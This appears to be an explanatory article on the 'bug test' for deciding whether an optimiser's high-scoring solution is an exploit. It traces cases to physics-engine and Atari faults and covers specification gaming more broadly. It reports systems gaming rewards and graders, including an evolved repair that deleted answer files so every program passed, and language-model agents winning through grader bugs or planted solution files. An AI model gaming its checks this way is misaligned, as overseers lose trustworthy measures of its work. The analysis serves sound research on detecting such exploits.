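# Reliance on Simulator or Implementation Bugs as a Test for AI Exploits

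## What the bug test says

In artificial intelligence research, an exploit is a solution that scores well on a task in a way that should not count as doing the task. Researchers usually find exploits when an optimiser, a procedure that tries many candidate solutions and keeps those with higher scores, produces a winner that does something nobody expected. Under the bug test, a solution is an exploit if its success depends on a bug in the environment's code. A bug is a place where code does not meet the standard it should meet. The environment is whatever the candidates act on and whatever scores them, such as a simulator or a game.

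Three results are the usual examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, first released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2020), a collection of anecdotes, describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred to swim. They reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, which made errors accumulate in the simulated physics. The collection also describes a player of the Atari game Q\*bert that found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked and it received endless points. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets, and never finished the course. Under the bug test, the swimmers and the Q\*bert player are exploits, but the boat is not, at least not obviously, even though it was clearly not racing.

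### How an optimiser searches

Most of the older cases come from evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of digital designs with small random changes, scores each copy with a fitness function (a formula the researcher writes to represent the goal) and breeds from the high scorers. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) towards whatever brings in more reward over time. Both methods represent the researcher's intentions only through these numbers, so they provide no basis for choosing between two candidates with the same score.

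In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, the player's goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that they cannot learn from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly reward the game's running score. In the 2021 NetHack competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues remark that the agents did not know this was undesirable and were simply maximising the feedback they received.

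The feedback depends on more than the scoring formula. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks turned out to have almost no connections and to ignore most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by doing the opposite of what had worked last time. The fitness function was fine, but the networks evolved to use a pattern in the order of presentation, which was as much a part of the environment as the scoring code.

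So the environment can include many parts. For an AI that plays Atari games, it includes the original game program, an emulator (software that imitates the old machine so that the program can run), and the code that reads the score and passes it on as reward. For an AI agent that writes software, it includes the files the agent can access and the grader, the code that decides whether a submitted program is correct.

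### Intent, specification, implementation

Suppose a town library's intent is to get children to read more over the summer. The librarian writes a specification and prints it on a poster. It awards one point for every book finished and a prize in September to the child with the most points. A volunteer then writes the implementation, a program that lets children log their books on a web form and adds up their points.

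One girl logs sixty picture books of twelve pages each. She has followed the poster and the program counts the books correctly, but the librarian is unhappy because she meant something she never wrote down. This error lies between intent and specification, and is usually called misspecification. A boy discovers that if he presses the button twice while the page is loading, the form records his book twice. This error is clear without asking the librarian what she intended, because the poster gives one point per book and the program gives two. It lies between specification and implementation, so it is a bug.

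The bug test compares the program with the poster and doesn't consider what the librarian wanted. It classifies the boy's extra points as an exploit but doesn't settle whether the girl's sixty picture books are one.

The three layers are easy to confuse with a similar scheme in Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, which separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy objective that goes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system ends up doing). Their third level is behaviour, whereas the third layer in the library example is code. A bug and a badly chosen objective therefore look alike in their scheme, since both appear as behaviour that departs from what the designer wants. They also describe a case that involves no code. A captive dolphin in Mississippi got fish for bringing rubbish to its handler,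 so it stored rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to hand in. The handler correctly applied a bad rule, so the dolphin's case is like the girl's.

### The two parts of the test

Written out, the bug test has two conditions:

1. The environment contains a bug.
2. The solution's score depends on that bug.

A result meets the test only if the simulator or implementation has a bug and the result relies on it. Most large programs have bugs, so finding one in a simulator is little evidence about a particular result. Reliance is how much the score would fall without the bug.

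A case from 1996 shows that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in midair, and after a change to their simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. The change had introduced a fault that disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved controller instead swung the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. Lehman and colleagues reasonably group the case with discoveries of bugs, since it exposed one. But the fault only made the task harder and does not seem to have contributed to the score, so the behaviour is not an exploit on the two-part test.

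More recent work on language models finds the same separation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares how often models win with and without four kinds of shortcut, including logical bugs. Reading a planted solution file consistently raised the win rate. Logical bugs clearly raised it in some environments but had a weak or inconsistent effect in others, and the models did not seem to understand how to use some shortcuts to win. A model can therefore trigger a bug and win even when the bug did not cause the win.

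Reliance on a bug also comes in degrees, and the test as stated has no threshold for how much counts. If the boy in the library read forty books and logged one of them twice, the bug gives him one of his forty-one points. The extra point matters only if another child also read forty.

Neither condition concerns what the system was trying to do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports on an agent that was asked to summarise a book chapter in a benchmark called WildClawBench. The agent read the file and stopped without producing a summary, but the scoring code gave it full credit. The paper treats this as a failure of the evaluator and finds no deliberate exploit by the agent. Under the bug test, the score is still an exploit because it rests entirely on a fault in the grader. The word "exploit" is slightly misleading here because it suggests that someone is to blame. Determining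 whether a system cheated requires a different kind of evidence.

The test is also ambiguous about results that don't rely on a bug, and much of the later trouble comes from this. On a one-way rule, relying on a bug is enough to make something an exploit, but a result without a bug stays undecided. A two-way rule adds that a result without a bug is not an exploit. The one-way rule is fairly safe. The two-way rule implies that the girl deserves her prize and that the circling boat is a legitimate racer.

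### Why people reach for it

Someone has to report what the intent was before anyone can say that a solution violates it. They usually do so after seeing the result, which has often embarrassed them. The bug test seems to avoid these problems by needing only the code, which anyone can read, change and run again.

Without the bug test, it is hard to tell an exploit from a good solution, as two surprising results show. In a block-stacking task, researchers rewarded a robot arm for the height of the bottom face of a red block, hoping that it would put the red block on a blue one. The arm flipped the red block over instead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that shocked expert players and turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place both results on one spectrum of unexpected solutions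 and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable. Surprise doesn't help either, because it depends on what the observer expected, whereas a bug at least looks like a fact about the program.

With the bug test, investigators also know when they can stop. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on a multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which input signal to forward, and the system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The experimenters suspected that the solution was exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran it on every possible case, and it got every case right. It needed so few rules because it used the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. Lehman and colleagues count this among the legitimate solutions. A stricter judge might ask whether a solution should rely on evaluation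 order, but the exhaustive test settled the original suspicion that the fitness score was wrong.

Knowing whether the reward or the environment failed also helps a team decide what to fix. Dharna and colleagues note that a flawed reward generally has to be revised, whereas when an agent exploits a hole in its environment, the environment usually has to be changed, by fixing the bug or enforcing a previously unwritten constraint.

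All of this depends on the claim that the code is enough to identify a bug. That claim is weaker than it looks, because code is faulty only by comparison with what it was supposed to do. The library had a poster to compare the code against, but many simulators have nothing similar.

### The sorting of cases in the literature

The way researchers sort their anecdotes reflects the idea behind the test. The first version of the collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) has 27 anecdotes, chosen from more than 90 submissions and sorted into four groups. "Selection gone wild" holds cases where experimenters rewarded something other than what they intended. For example, Sims rewarded his early walkers for average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. "Unintended debugging" holds cases where evolution exposed and used unknown faults in software or hardware, including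 the twitching swimmers. "Exceeded expectations" holds solutions that were better than the experimenters had hoped, and "convergence with biology" holds solutions that resemble those found in nature. The journal version has 32 anecdotes and renames "selection gone wild" as "misspecified fitness functions".

The categories "selection gone wild" and "unintended debugging" roughly correspond to misspecification and bugs, but the line between them shifted. The 2018 version lists three stories under bugs in simulators. In one, an optimiser designed a lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. In another, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point in space. In the third, geological layouts fitted the echoes of controlled explosions very well, but an expert dismissed them as absurd. Lehman and colleagues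 moved all three to the misspecified fitness functions in the journal version. The move is clearly right for the lens, since the design met the formal specifications of the problem and there was no faulty code to point to. The carbon case is harder to classify, because the physicists' energy model failed to rule out atoms on top of one another, which could be called a missing rule or a defect in the program about equally well.

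Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward, so exploiting simulator bugs is one class of specification gaming among several. Their example is a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They place the circling boat under badly designed rewards. They attribute the robot's sliding to "a failure of abstraction", in which the designers assumed something false about the simulator's physics. Designers can make the same mistake about the real world, where there is no simulator to patch, so on this view the bug test detects only a symptom of the problem. They also point out that a loophole does no harm if the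 only purpose is to find out how well an algorithm maximises a given score.

Later works distinguish the two kinds of fault, with varying confidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking, a common synonym for specification gaming, and simulator bugs as separate entries in a troubleshooting table. Dharna and colleagues divide their cases into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments together specify a task.

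Nobody in this literature seems to state the bug test outright as a criterion, though it is implicit in how cases are sorted. The closest statement is in the journal version of Lehman and colleagues, which introduces "legitimate solutions" as those that go beyond what the experimenter expected "rather than subverting experimenter intent or exploiting latent bugs". This contains the one-way rule that a solution relying on a bug is illegitimate. It does not support the two-way rule, under which a solution that relies on no bug is not an exploit, because subverting the experimenter's intent also makes a solution illegitimate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, takes up the reliance condition without mentioning bugs in particular. It says that a defensible report of reward hacking should state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is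 closed. It also recommends that each report state its rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, which would hardly be necessary if the field shared one.

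## Tracing a result to a bug in a physics engine

Applying the bug test requires finding the bug. In physics simulations, the search usually starts with a movement that looks wrong. The researcher watches the winning creature or controller for the moment it gains speed or height it should not have, then examines the code that computed that moment. This code is part of the physics engine, the software that calculates how simulated bodies move and collide. Most of the faults below involve the engine's handling of contact, its time step, or its rule for advancing motion by one step.

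### How a physics engine moves a body

A real body moves continuously, but an engine computes its position only at separate instants. The gap between two instants is the time step, h. In the cases below it ranges from under a hundredth of a second to about six hundredths. At each instant the engine adds up the forces on a body, divides by the mass to get the acceleration, and estimates where the body will be at the next instant. This estimate is called numerical integration. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step:

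- new position = old position + h × old velocity
- new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. In one second it covers 17.5 metres. Euler's method with a single one-second step gives 20 metres, because the braking has no effect on position until the step is over. With ten steps of a tenth of a second, it gives 17.75 metres. Smaller steps are more accurate but need more computing. Runge-Kutta methods calculate the acceleration at several points within each step and combine the results, which usually makes the error much smaller. Adaptive versions also estimate the error and shorten the step when it gets too large.

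Contact is harder to simulate. A falling block can be above the floor at one time step and partly inside it at the next, because the engine computes nothing in between. Collision detection checks for such overlaps, and collision response is what the engine does about them. It may apply an impulse, which changes the velocity at once, or a penalty force, which acts like a spring and pushes harder the deeper the overlap. Solid bodies never overlap in reality, so no physical law gives the exact push, and the programmers have to choose a rule.

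The physics engine's errors are too small to notice in ordinary movement, but an optimiser selects for any odd body or movement that benefits from them.

### How Sims evolved his creatures

The best-known case involves the block creatures that Sims bred in the early 1990s. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes how he selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following or competing for control of a cube.

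Each creature's genes were a graph of growth instructions. Each node described one kind of rigid block, including its dimensions and the type of joint that attached it to its parent. Connections between nodes gave the position, angle and scale of each attached part. A connection could lead back to its own node, so one node could grow into a long tail. Two connections to the same node could produce a pair of matching flippers.

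The controller was part of the same graph. Each node contained a small network of functions, such as sums, thresholds and oscillators, which turned sensor readings of joint angle, contact and light into forces at the joints. When the computer copied a body part, it copied that part's controller too. Body and behaviour therefore evolved together, and a mutation could change a flipper or the rhythm at which it beat.

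For swimming, Sims switched gravity off and added a drag force to every moving surface. The score was the speed of the creature's centre of mass. He rewarded straight swimming over circling and gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a creature could not win with one initial push. A typical population had 300 creatures, of which the best fifth survived each generation. Most runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, or roughly 12,000 to 24,000 different creatures. On a parallel computer with 32 processors, a run of 100 generations took about three hours.

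Sims limited the muscle force at each joint in proportion to the larger cross-section of the two blocks it connected. A small block attached to a large body could therefore have a muscle far too strong for its weight, and the creature could shake it very fast.

### The swimmers and the energy leak

Lehman and colleagues attribute the twitching swimmers to the simulator's initial use of Euler integration. This method worked well for typical motion but produced errors when parts moved quickly, so the creatures gained free energy by twitching rapidly.

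An idealised weight on a spring shows where such energy can come from, though the numbers here are not Sims's. The weight has a mass of one kilogram and a natural frequency of ω radians per second, so at distance x from its rest position its acceleration is −ω²x. Its energy is ½(v² + ω²x²), where v is its velocity. On a perfect spring, this energy never changes.

One Euler step turns x into x + hv and v into v − hω²x. When these go into the energy formula, two terms of size 2hω²xv appear with opposite signs and cancel. What remains is the old energy multiplied by

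1 + (ωh)²

The factor is always greater than one, so the energy grows at every step, regardless of the weight's position or velocity. The first step after release shows why. If the weight is released from one metre out, with ω = 20 and h = 0.01 seconds, it starts with 200 joules of energy. Its velocity is still zero during the first step, so its position does not change, but the acceleration of −400 metres per second squared gives it a speed of 4 metres per second. The weight has gained 8 joules of kinetic energy, and the spring has lost none of its stored energy.

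The effect depends on how fast the motion is. With h = 0.01 and a slow spring, ω = 1, the energy grows by a factor of 1.0001 per step, or about 10% in ten seconds, and a person watching would see nothing odd. With ω = 20 the factor is 1.04, and the energy doubles about every 0.18 seconds, before the spring completes one full swing. The energy grows at a rate of roughly ω²h per second, so a motion 20 times as fast gains energy 400 times as quickly, while halving the time step only halves the rate.

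If water drag slows the weight with a force of c times its velocity, the oscillation grows only when c is less than ω²h. That threshold is 0.01 for the slow spring and 4 for the fast one, so a drag of c = 1 would stop the growth in the slow spring but not in the fast one. This is probably close to why Euler looked adequate at first. Creatures that moved like animals lost more energy to drag than the integrator added, and only very quick twitching gained energy overall. A spring is only a rough model of a swimmer, but Sims's creatures did have joints with spring forces that pushed back when they bent past their limits.

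Sims's 1994 technical description does not mention Euler integration. It describes a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which estimates its own error and adapts the step size, taking one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. This is consistent with the later account if Sims replaced the integrator after seeing the twitching swimmers and then published the repaired version. The wording "first used" in the later account, which Sims co-wrote, suggests that he did. However, the Euler story was published more than twenty years after the event, and it is an inference that the repair was a change of integrator.

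Sims warned at the time that bugs that leak energy, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics model, though not necessarily the most practical one. His page for the video also mentions a blooper reel showing unexpected methods of cheating.

After the repairs, the same kind of selection for swimming speed produced many simple paddlers and tail-waggers. Some creatures sculled with specialised appendages, some used a pair of symmetrical flippers, and several long, many-segmented ones wound through the water like snakes. The scoring rule could therefore produce real swimming once the free energy was gone, which is some evidence that the fault was in the physics engine.

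### The jumpers and the collision code

For jumping, Sims could score a creature by the maximum height of its lowest part above the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures gained height through an error in the collision code, which threw the whole creature into the air when two of its body parts touched at their corners in a certain way.

This movement is suspicious on physical grounds, even without looking at the code. When one part of a body pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard, so the forces cancel for the body as a whole. Only an outside force can lift the centre of mass, and for a jumper the only upward one is the push of the ground. A creature can jump fairly by bringing its limbs together in a way that also drives a foot downwards. But if the ground supplied too little force to account for the height, the collision code must have added the rest of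 the force.

The collision code also had to handle unusual cases here. Sims let connected blocks overlap near their joints, since otherwise they could hardly bend, and the code used trimmed shapes when it tested them against each other. Contact between two corners is also hard to handle, because there is no flat face to determine the direction of the push. These details do not identify the faulty line, which the published accounts do not give, but they suggest why ordinary walking and swimming did not expose it earlier.

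Some genes also produced creatures whose blocks overlapped at the start of a test, and a collision response that pushes overlapping blocks apart would release them like a compressed spring. Sims first ran a short simulation to let the blocks separate, then discarded creatures whose blocks still overlapped. After the collision error was fixed, selection for jumping produced simple jumpers, though with less variety than selection for swimming or walking.

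### Soft robots that enlarged the time step

In Sims's cases, the time step was a background condition of the simulation. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots, built from many deformable cells, in a simulator where the robot's body influenced the time step.

To save computation, the simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The population therefore evolved toward bodies of only a few cells, which got longer steps. During a long step, the bottom cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the resulting vibration carried the robots quickly across the floor.

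An idealised calculation shows why the step length, h, matters so much. A cell falling at speed v can travel as far as vh into the floor before the next check. Suppose the engine then treats this depth as the compression of a spring with stiffness k. The spring holds an energy of ½k(vh)², although the cell has not yet lost any speed in compressing it. This extra energy is kh²/m times the cell's kinetic energy, where m is its mass. Since k/m is the square of the natural frequency ω, the ratio is (ωh)², the same quantity as in the Euler example. A step ten times as long can therefore add up to a hundred times as much energy at each bounce.

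To fix the problem, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed the time step calculation so that cells sank less into the floor. The free energy had come from the combination of the shortcut for choosing the time step and the rule for pushing cells out of the floor, each of which did roughly what its programmer intended. Lehman and colleagues attribute the case to edge cases that both the simulator and the experimental design handled poorly. Applying the bug test here requires counting a faulty interaction between two pieces of code as a bug.

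### The brake that seemed to stop every aircraft

Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University, used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to write a brake controller for aircraft landing on a short runway. The aircraft hooks a cable, and two drums resist as the cable unrolls. The controller has to set the brake pressure so that the aircraft stops in time without harming the pilot or damaging the aircraft or the cable.

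*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) lists the requirements. Aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. They had to stop within 335 metres without decelerating at more than 2.8 times gravity or exceeding limits on the forces on the cable and the aircraft. The simulator advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, and the controller chose a new pressure after every ten metres of cable. Each broken limit added a penalty, so a perfect program scored zero.

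Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but it almost immediately produced programs that braked even heavy bombers nearly perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator and found that the programs had pushed one of its force calculations outside its valid range.

The published accounts differ on how the programs did this. In the collection, the programs made the force so large that the number overflowed to zero, and a force of zero meant no stress. In Feldt (2002), *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, the programs instead returned "not a number" (NaN), a special value for undefined results, in one particular state of the simulation. The simulator mishandled this value and recorded a successful stop that used no energy.

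Feldt's own version is more convincing. His controllers calculated with floating-point numbers, which become infinity when they grow too large instead of rolling over to zero. Infinity minus infinity gives NaN, so an enormous force could still have been the first step, and the two accounts may describe the same event at different levels of detail. NaN also easily explains how a program can avoid penalties. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a limit is false, so code that adds a penalty when the force exceeds the limit adds nothing.

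The exploit worked so well that every program in the population soon used it, so Feldt could use any one of them to trace the fault. It was easy to see once he followed a single simulated landing from start to finish. He fixed it, checked the rest of the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

The results in the 1998 paper probably come from the repaired simulator, since they don't show instant perfect scores, although the paper's account of the experiment does not mention the fault. Feldt ran the system 80 times, with 1,000 programs evolving for 200 generations in each run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. These programs succeeded in 87% of cases on average, with a range of 64% to 96%. Feldt also warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it is a single point of failure for every evolved program.

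### Engines that the researchers did not write

Sims built his own simulator, and Feldt had a colleague's simulator that he could read and correct. Many later projects used commercial engines, where a bug may be in code the research team did not write and has no reason to suspect.

In the video game NERO, players train teams of robot soldiers whose neural networks evolve during play. UT Austin's *Project NERO* dates the project's start to October 2003 and describes it as a way to bring the university's research into a commercial game engine. Players put walls in front of their robots so that the robots would learn to go round them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque engine. After the team closed the loophole, the robots learned to walk round the walls.

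The wiggle evolved repeatedly, which was a useful clue that it came from a fault in the engine, present for every population. A lucky accident in one run would be hard to reproduce.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using a physics engine from MathEngine, their employer at the time. They tried to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve with its time step of 0.05 seconds. Numerical errors then built up until the creature "exploded". The solver that kept the joints together failed to reach an answer, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

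A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable but slower. Taylor and Massey kept the step and added checks. The engine issued warnings when it was close to failure, so they stopped a creature's test when its warnings passed a threshold. They also watched for very high velocities and stopped any creature that had already exploded. With these checks, their runs produced snake-like swimmers, corkscrewing swimmers and crawlers. The checks discarded suspect creatures without repairing the engine. This is practical and takes little computation, but it may also remove a creature that moves fast without exploiting an error, and it can miss errors too small to trigger a warning.

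They found weaknesses in every physics engine they tried, including the widely used Havok, though newer versions were more stable. They thought evolution would almost inevitably encounter such weaknesses, whichever engine a researcher chose.

Thomas Ray used the same engine and liked its instability. He picked creatures himself, for their looks, and he liked some whose parts flew apart and then returned to their proper places. He rejected only those that could not recover. The ones he liked depended on the engine's failure to hold joints together, so they meet both conditions of the bug test. But it would be strange to call them exploits, because Ray saw what they did and chose them for it. This is a problem even for the cautious one-way rule, which assumes here that the person who set the task wanted realistic physics, as Sims and Feldt did but Ray did not.

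OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents give another reason to look at the code before calling a behavior a bug. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area by exploiting how the engine handled contact, which resembles the collision faults above. Seekers learned to climb onto a box, grip it and ride it to the hiders. This looks just as impossible, but the engine correctly computed the consequences of the environment's rules. The agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the environment did not require them to push against the floor. An investigator cannot tell from the engine's code alone whether the missing requirement is a bug.

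### Warning signs

The published cases are probably a poor sample of all such faults. Feldt quotes the researcher Peter Bentley, who observed that developers usually close each loophole with another constraint and never report it. Still, the traced cases share features that help identify which results deserve a closer look.

The most obvious sign of a bug is a score that is too good too early. Feldt's brakes were nearly perfect when he expected slow progress. But this sign can mislead. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and, in his second set of experiments, scored them by the height of the block that had started out lowest. Some scored nearly ten times better than before. They were tall poles with heavy heads that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. The physics was right, but his way of measuring a jump was flawed.

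Near-perfect results across very different solutions or test cases are also suspicious, because some cases should be harder than others. In the later tests of Feldt's 80 controllers, light, fast aircraft were especially hard to stop within the limits, and there were 22 test cases on which 79 of the 80 programs failed. Perfect scores for both light aircraft and heavy bombers therefore suggest that the score no longer depends on what the controllers do. The same pattern occurred outside physics in experiments with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Many perfect solutions suddenly appeared in one generation, though the programs were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and without those files the scoring code gave every program full marks.

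The most reliable check for physical tasks is to compare energy before and after. A creature's kinetic and potential energy cannot exceed what it started with plus the work its muscles have done. A researcher can switch the muscles off, let the body move and add up its total energy at every step. If the total rises with no outside source of energy, the engine has a bug. The check also works when energy disappears. Feldt's most energetic aircraft carried 88 million joules. To stop it in 335 metres, the brakes have to apply an average force of about 263,000 newtons, so no controller could have stopped it with hardly any force. The check can miss bugs that don't create or destroy energy. A robot that climbs a wall has motors, which might supply enough energy for the climb, so the fault in NERO could have passed this test.

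A less obvious sign of a bug is a population that drifts towards an extreme. Cheney's robots became as small as the rules allowed, because small bodies lengthened the time step. Sims's swimmers moved tiny parts very quickly, which is where Euler integration is least accurate. When a winning design sits at the edge of some range, the simulator may be behaving differently there. An easy way to check is to rerun the design with a shorter time step. A real swimming stroke should hardly change, while a gain from integration error should shrink with the step.

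Sometimes a closer look shows that a result did not depend on a bug in the engine. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved walking styles for a six-legged robot and sorted them by how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a way. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this among the legitimate solutions.

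## Tracing a score to a bug in an Atari game

Many bugs in physics engines are recognizable because they produce movement that breaks the laws of motion. Programmers invented the rules of an Atari game, so a creature hopping between floating cubes is not evidence of a bug. The first clue is usually the score, which an investigator has to trace back through several programs that different people wrote over several decades.

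The Q\*bert player with the blinking platforms is the best-documented case. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of each cube it lands on. The level ends when every cube has the target colour. An enemy called Coily chases the player, and the player loses a life if it jumps off the edge.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) wrote *Back to Basics* to test whether a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s could play Atari games as well as the more specialised one that OpenAI had published in 2017, not to find bugs. An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm that improves a long list of numbers by adding random noise to it.

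### How the player evolved

The numbers here were the 1.7 million weights of a neural network. The network received four recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave a value to each joystick action. The player always took the action with the highest value. Each round of evolution had four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add different random noise to each.
2. Let each copy play one game and record its score.
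3. Rank the copies by score and keep the noise of the best 50.
4. Average that noise, giving more weight to the higher ranks, and add the average to the current network.

The new network is θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀), where θ is the current network, σ sets the size of the noise, and εⱼ is the noise of the copy ranked j. The weight wⱼ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(j), and the weights add up to one. The best copy gets about 8% of the weight, the top ten get about half, and the fiftieth gets about 0.02%. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that finds a bug and scores a million has no more influence than a copy that ranks first by ten points.

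The experiment covered eight games: Alien, BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, the team trained each algorithm three times, for ten hours on 400 processors. One processor tested the current network and the other 399 each ran two copies of the game, for a total of 798. A game could last at most 25,000 steps. If a step is one decision, held for four frames, that is 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play.

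Evolution could find strategies that sacrificed lives for points, because a game continued after the player lost a life. The team also left rewards at their full size, whereas some reinforcement learning systems clip them so that large and small rewards count the same. As a result, the networks often chased large rewards and neglected the game's main objective. In Alien, for instance, the player picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appeared. Nobody has suggested that this odd strategy depends on a bug.

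### Two strategies on the first level

Two of the Q\*bert strategies looked even odder. In one, the player collected some points and then stopped making progress through the level. It waited until Coily was beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and Coily followed and died. According to the preprint, the player lost a life each time, but killing Coily earned enough points for an extra life, so the player could keep repeating the trick.

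In the other strategy, the player finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the step limit ended the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues changed their account of the baiting strategy in the conference version later that year, describing it as a known bug in which the game fails to count the player's jump as a lost life. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a catalogue of the cartridge's quirks, supports this. It credits Tom E. Swingle with a very similar trick, jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind. The evolved player instead jumped off to the left, from the block to the left of the top.

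The change affects the result of the bug test. In the preprint's account, every rule worked as it should, so the strategy relied on no bug. The conference version instead describes a strategy that depends on the game failing to take away a life. Watching whether the number of remaining lives goes down after the jump would show which account is right, without anyone having to read the code.

### What the bug did to the numbers

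Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each trained network on 30 games and reported the mean score and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. These are the Q\*bert results after the full training time. Each column ranks its three runs separately.

| Run | Basic strategy | OpenAI's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
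| Lowest mean | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The number in the top left is suspicious because it is about sixteen times the next-best mean and its standard deviation is larger than the mean. A Q\*bert score cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide points to a few very high scores among many ordinary ones. The preprint confirms this. The same network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, which differed only in a random delay of up to 30 do-nothing actions at the start.

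The following breakdown of the mean is not in the paper and depends on an assumed score for the low games. Thirty games with a mean of 263,242 total about 7.9 million points. If the 22 low games scored about 15,000 each, close to the next-best run, they contributed 330,000 points, and the other eight averaged about 946,000 and supplied about 96% of the total. The result changes little if the low games scored only 5,000 each, in which case the other eight averaged about 973,000 and supplied almost 99%.

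The standard deviation offers a check. Eight games at 946,000 and 22 at 15,000 would have a standard deviation of about 412,000, or about 428,000 with the lower assumption. The published figure is 433,050, so the split between eight very high scores and 22 ordinary ones accounts for nearly all of the spread.

The network therefore probably never scored near the mean of 263,242 in a single game. The median would have hidden the bug completely, since most scores were low. Short tests can also miss it. If a bug appears in 8 out of 30 games, a two-game test will miss it more than half the time.

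The bug also affects the comparison between the algorithms. Chrabaszcz and colleagues count this run among the basic strategy's nine significant wins in 24 comparisons. They decide the winner by the mean score, but their significance test compares the ranks of the scores and ignores their size. OpenAI's strategy scored exactly 12,775 in all 30 games. If the basic strategy scored less than that in its 22 low games, OpenAI's strategy did better in most games, and the significant difference in ranks would be in its favour.

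### Where the error could lie

The score in the table came through at least four pieces of software, and a fault in any of them could have raised it.

- **The cartridge program** is the original game. Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* credits Dave Hampton with the version for the Atari 2600 home console, which is a separate program from the arcade game that Warren Davis wrote.
- **The emulator** is a program called Stella.
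- **The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE)** connects the emulator to a learning algorithm. It passes on the joystick actions, works out the reward from the game's score and detects when the game is over. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* dates it to 2013, at the University of Alberta.
- **The wrapper** is the code that the research team puts around the environment. Here it held each action for four frames, merged neighbouring frames to remove flicker, shrank the image and added the random delay at the start.

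A bug in the cartridge program should also appear on a real console, while a bug in the emulator should not. If ALE or the wrapper is wrong, the game may look normal on screen while the reward doesn't match the points displayed.

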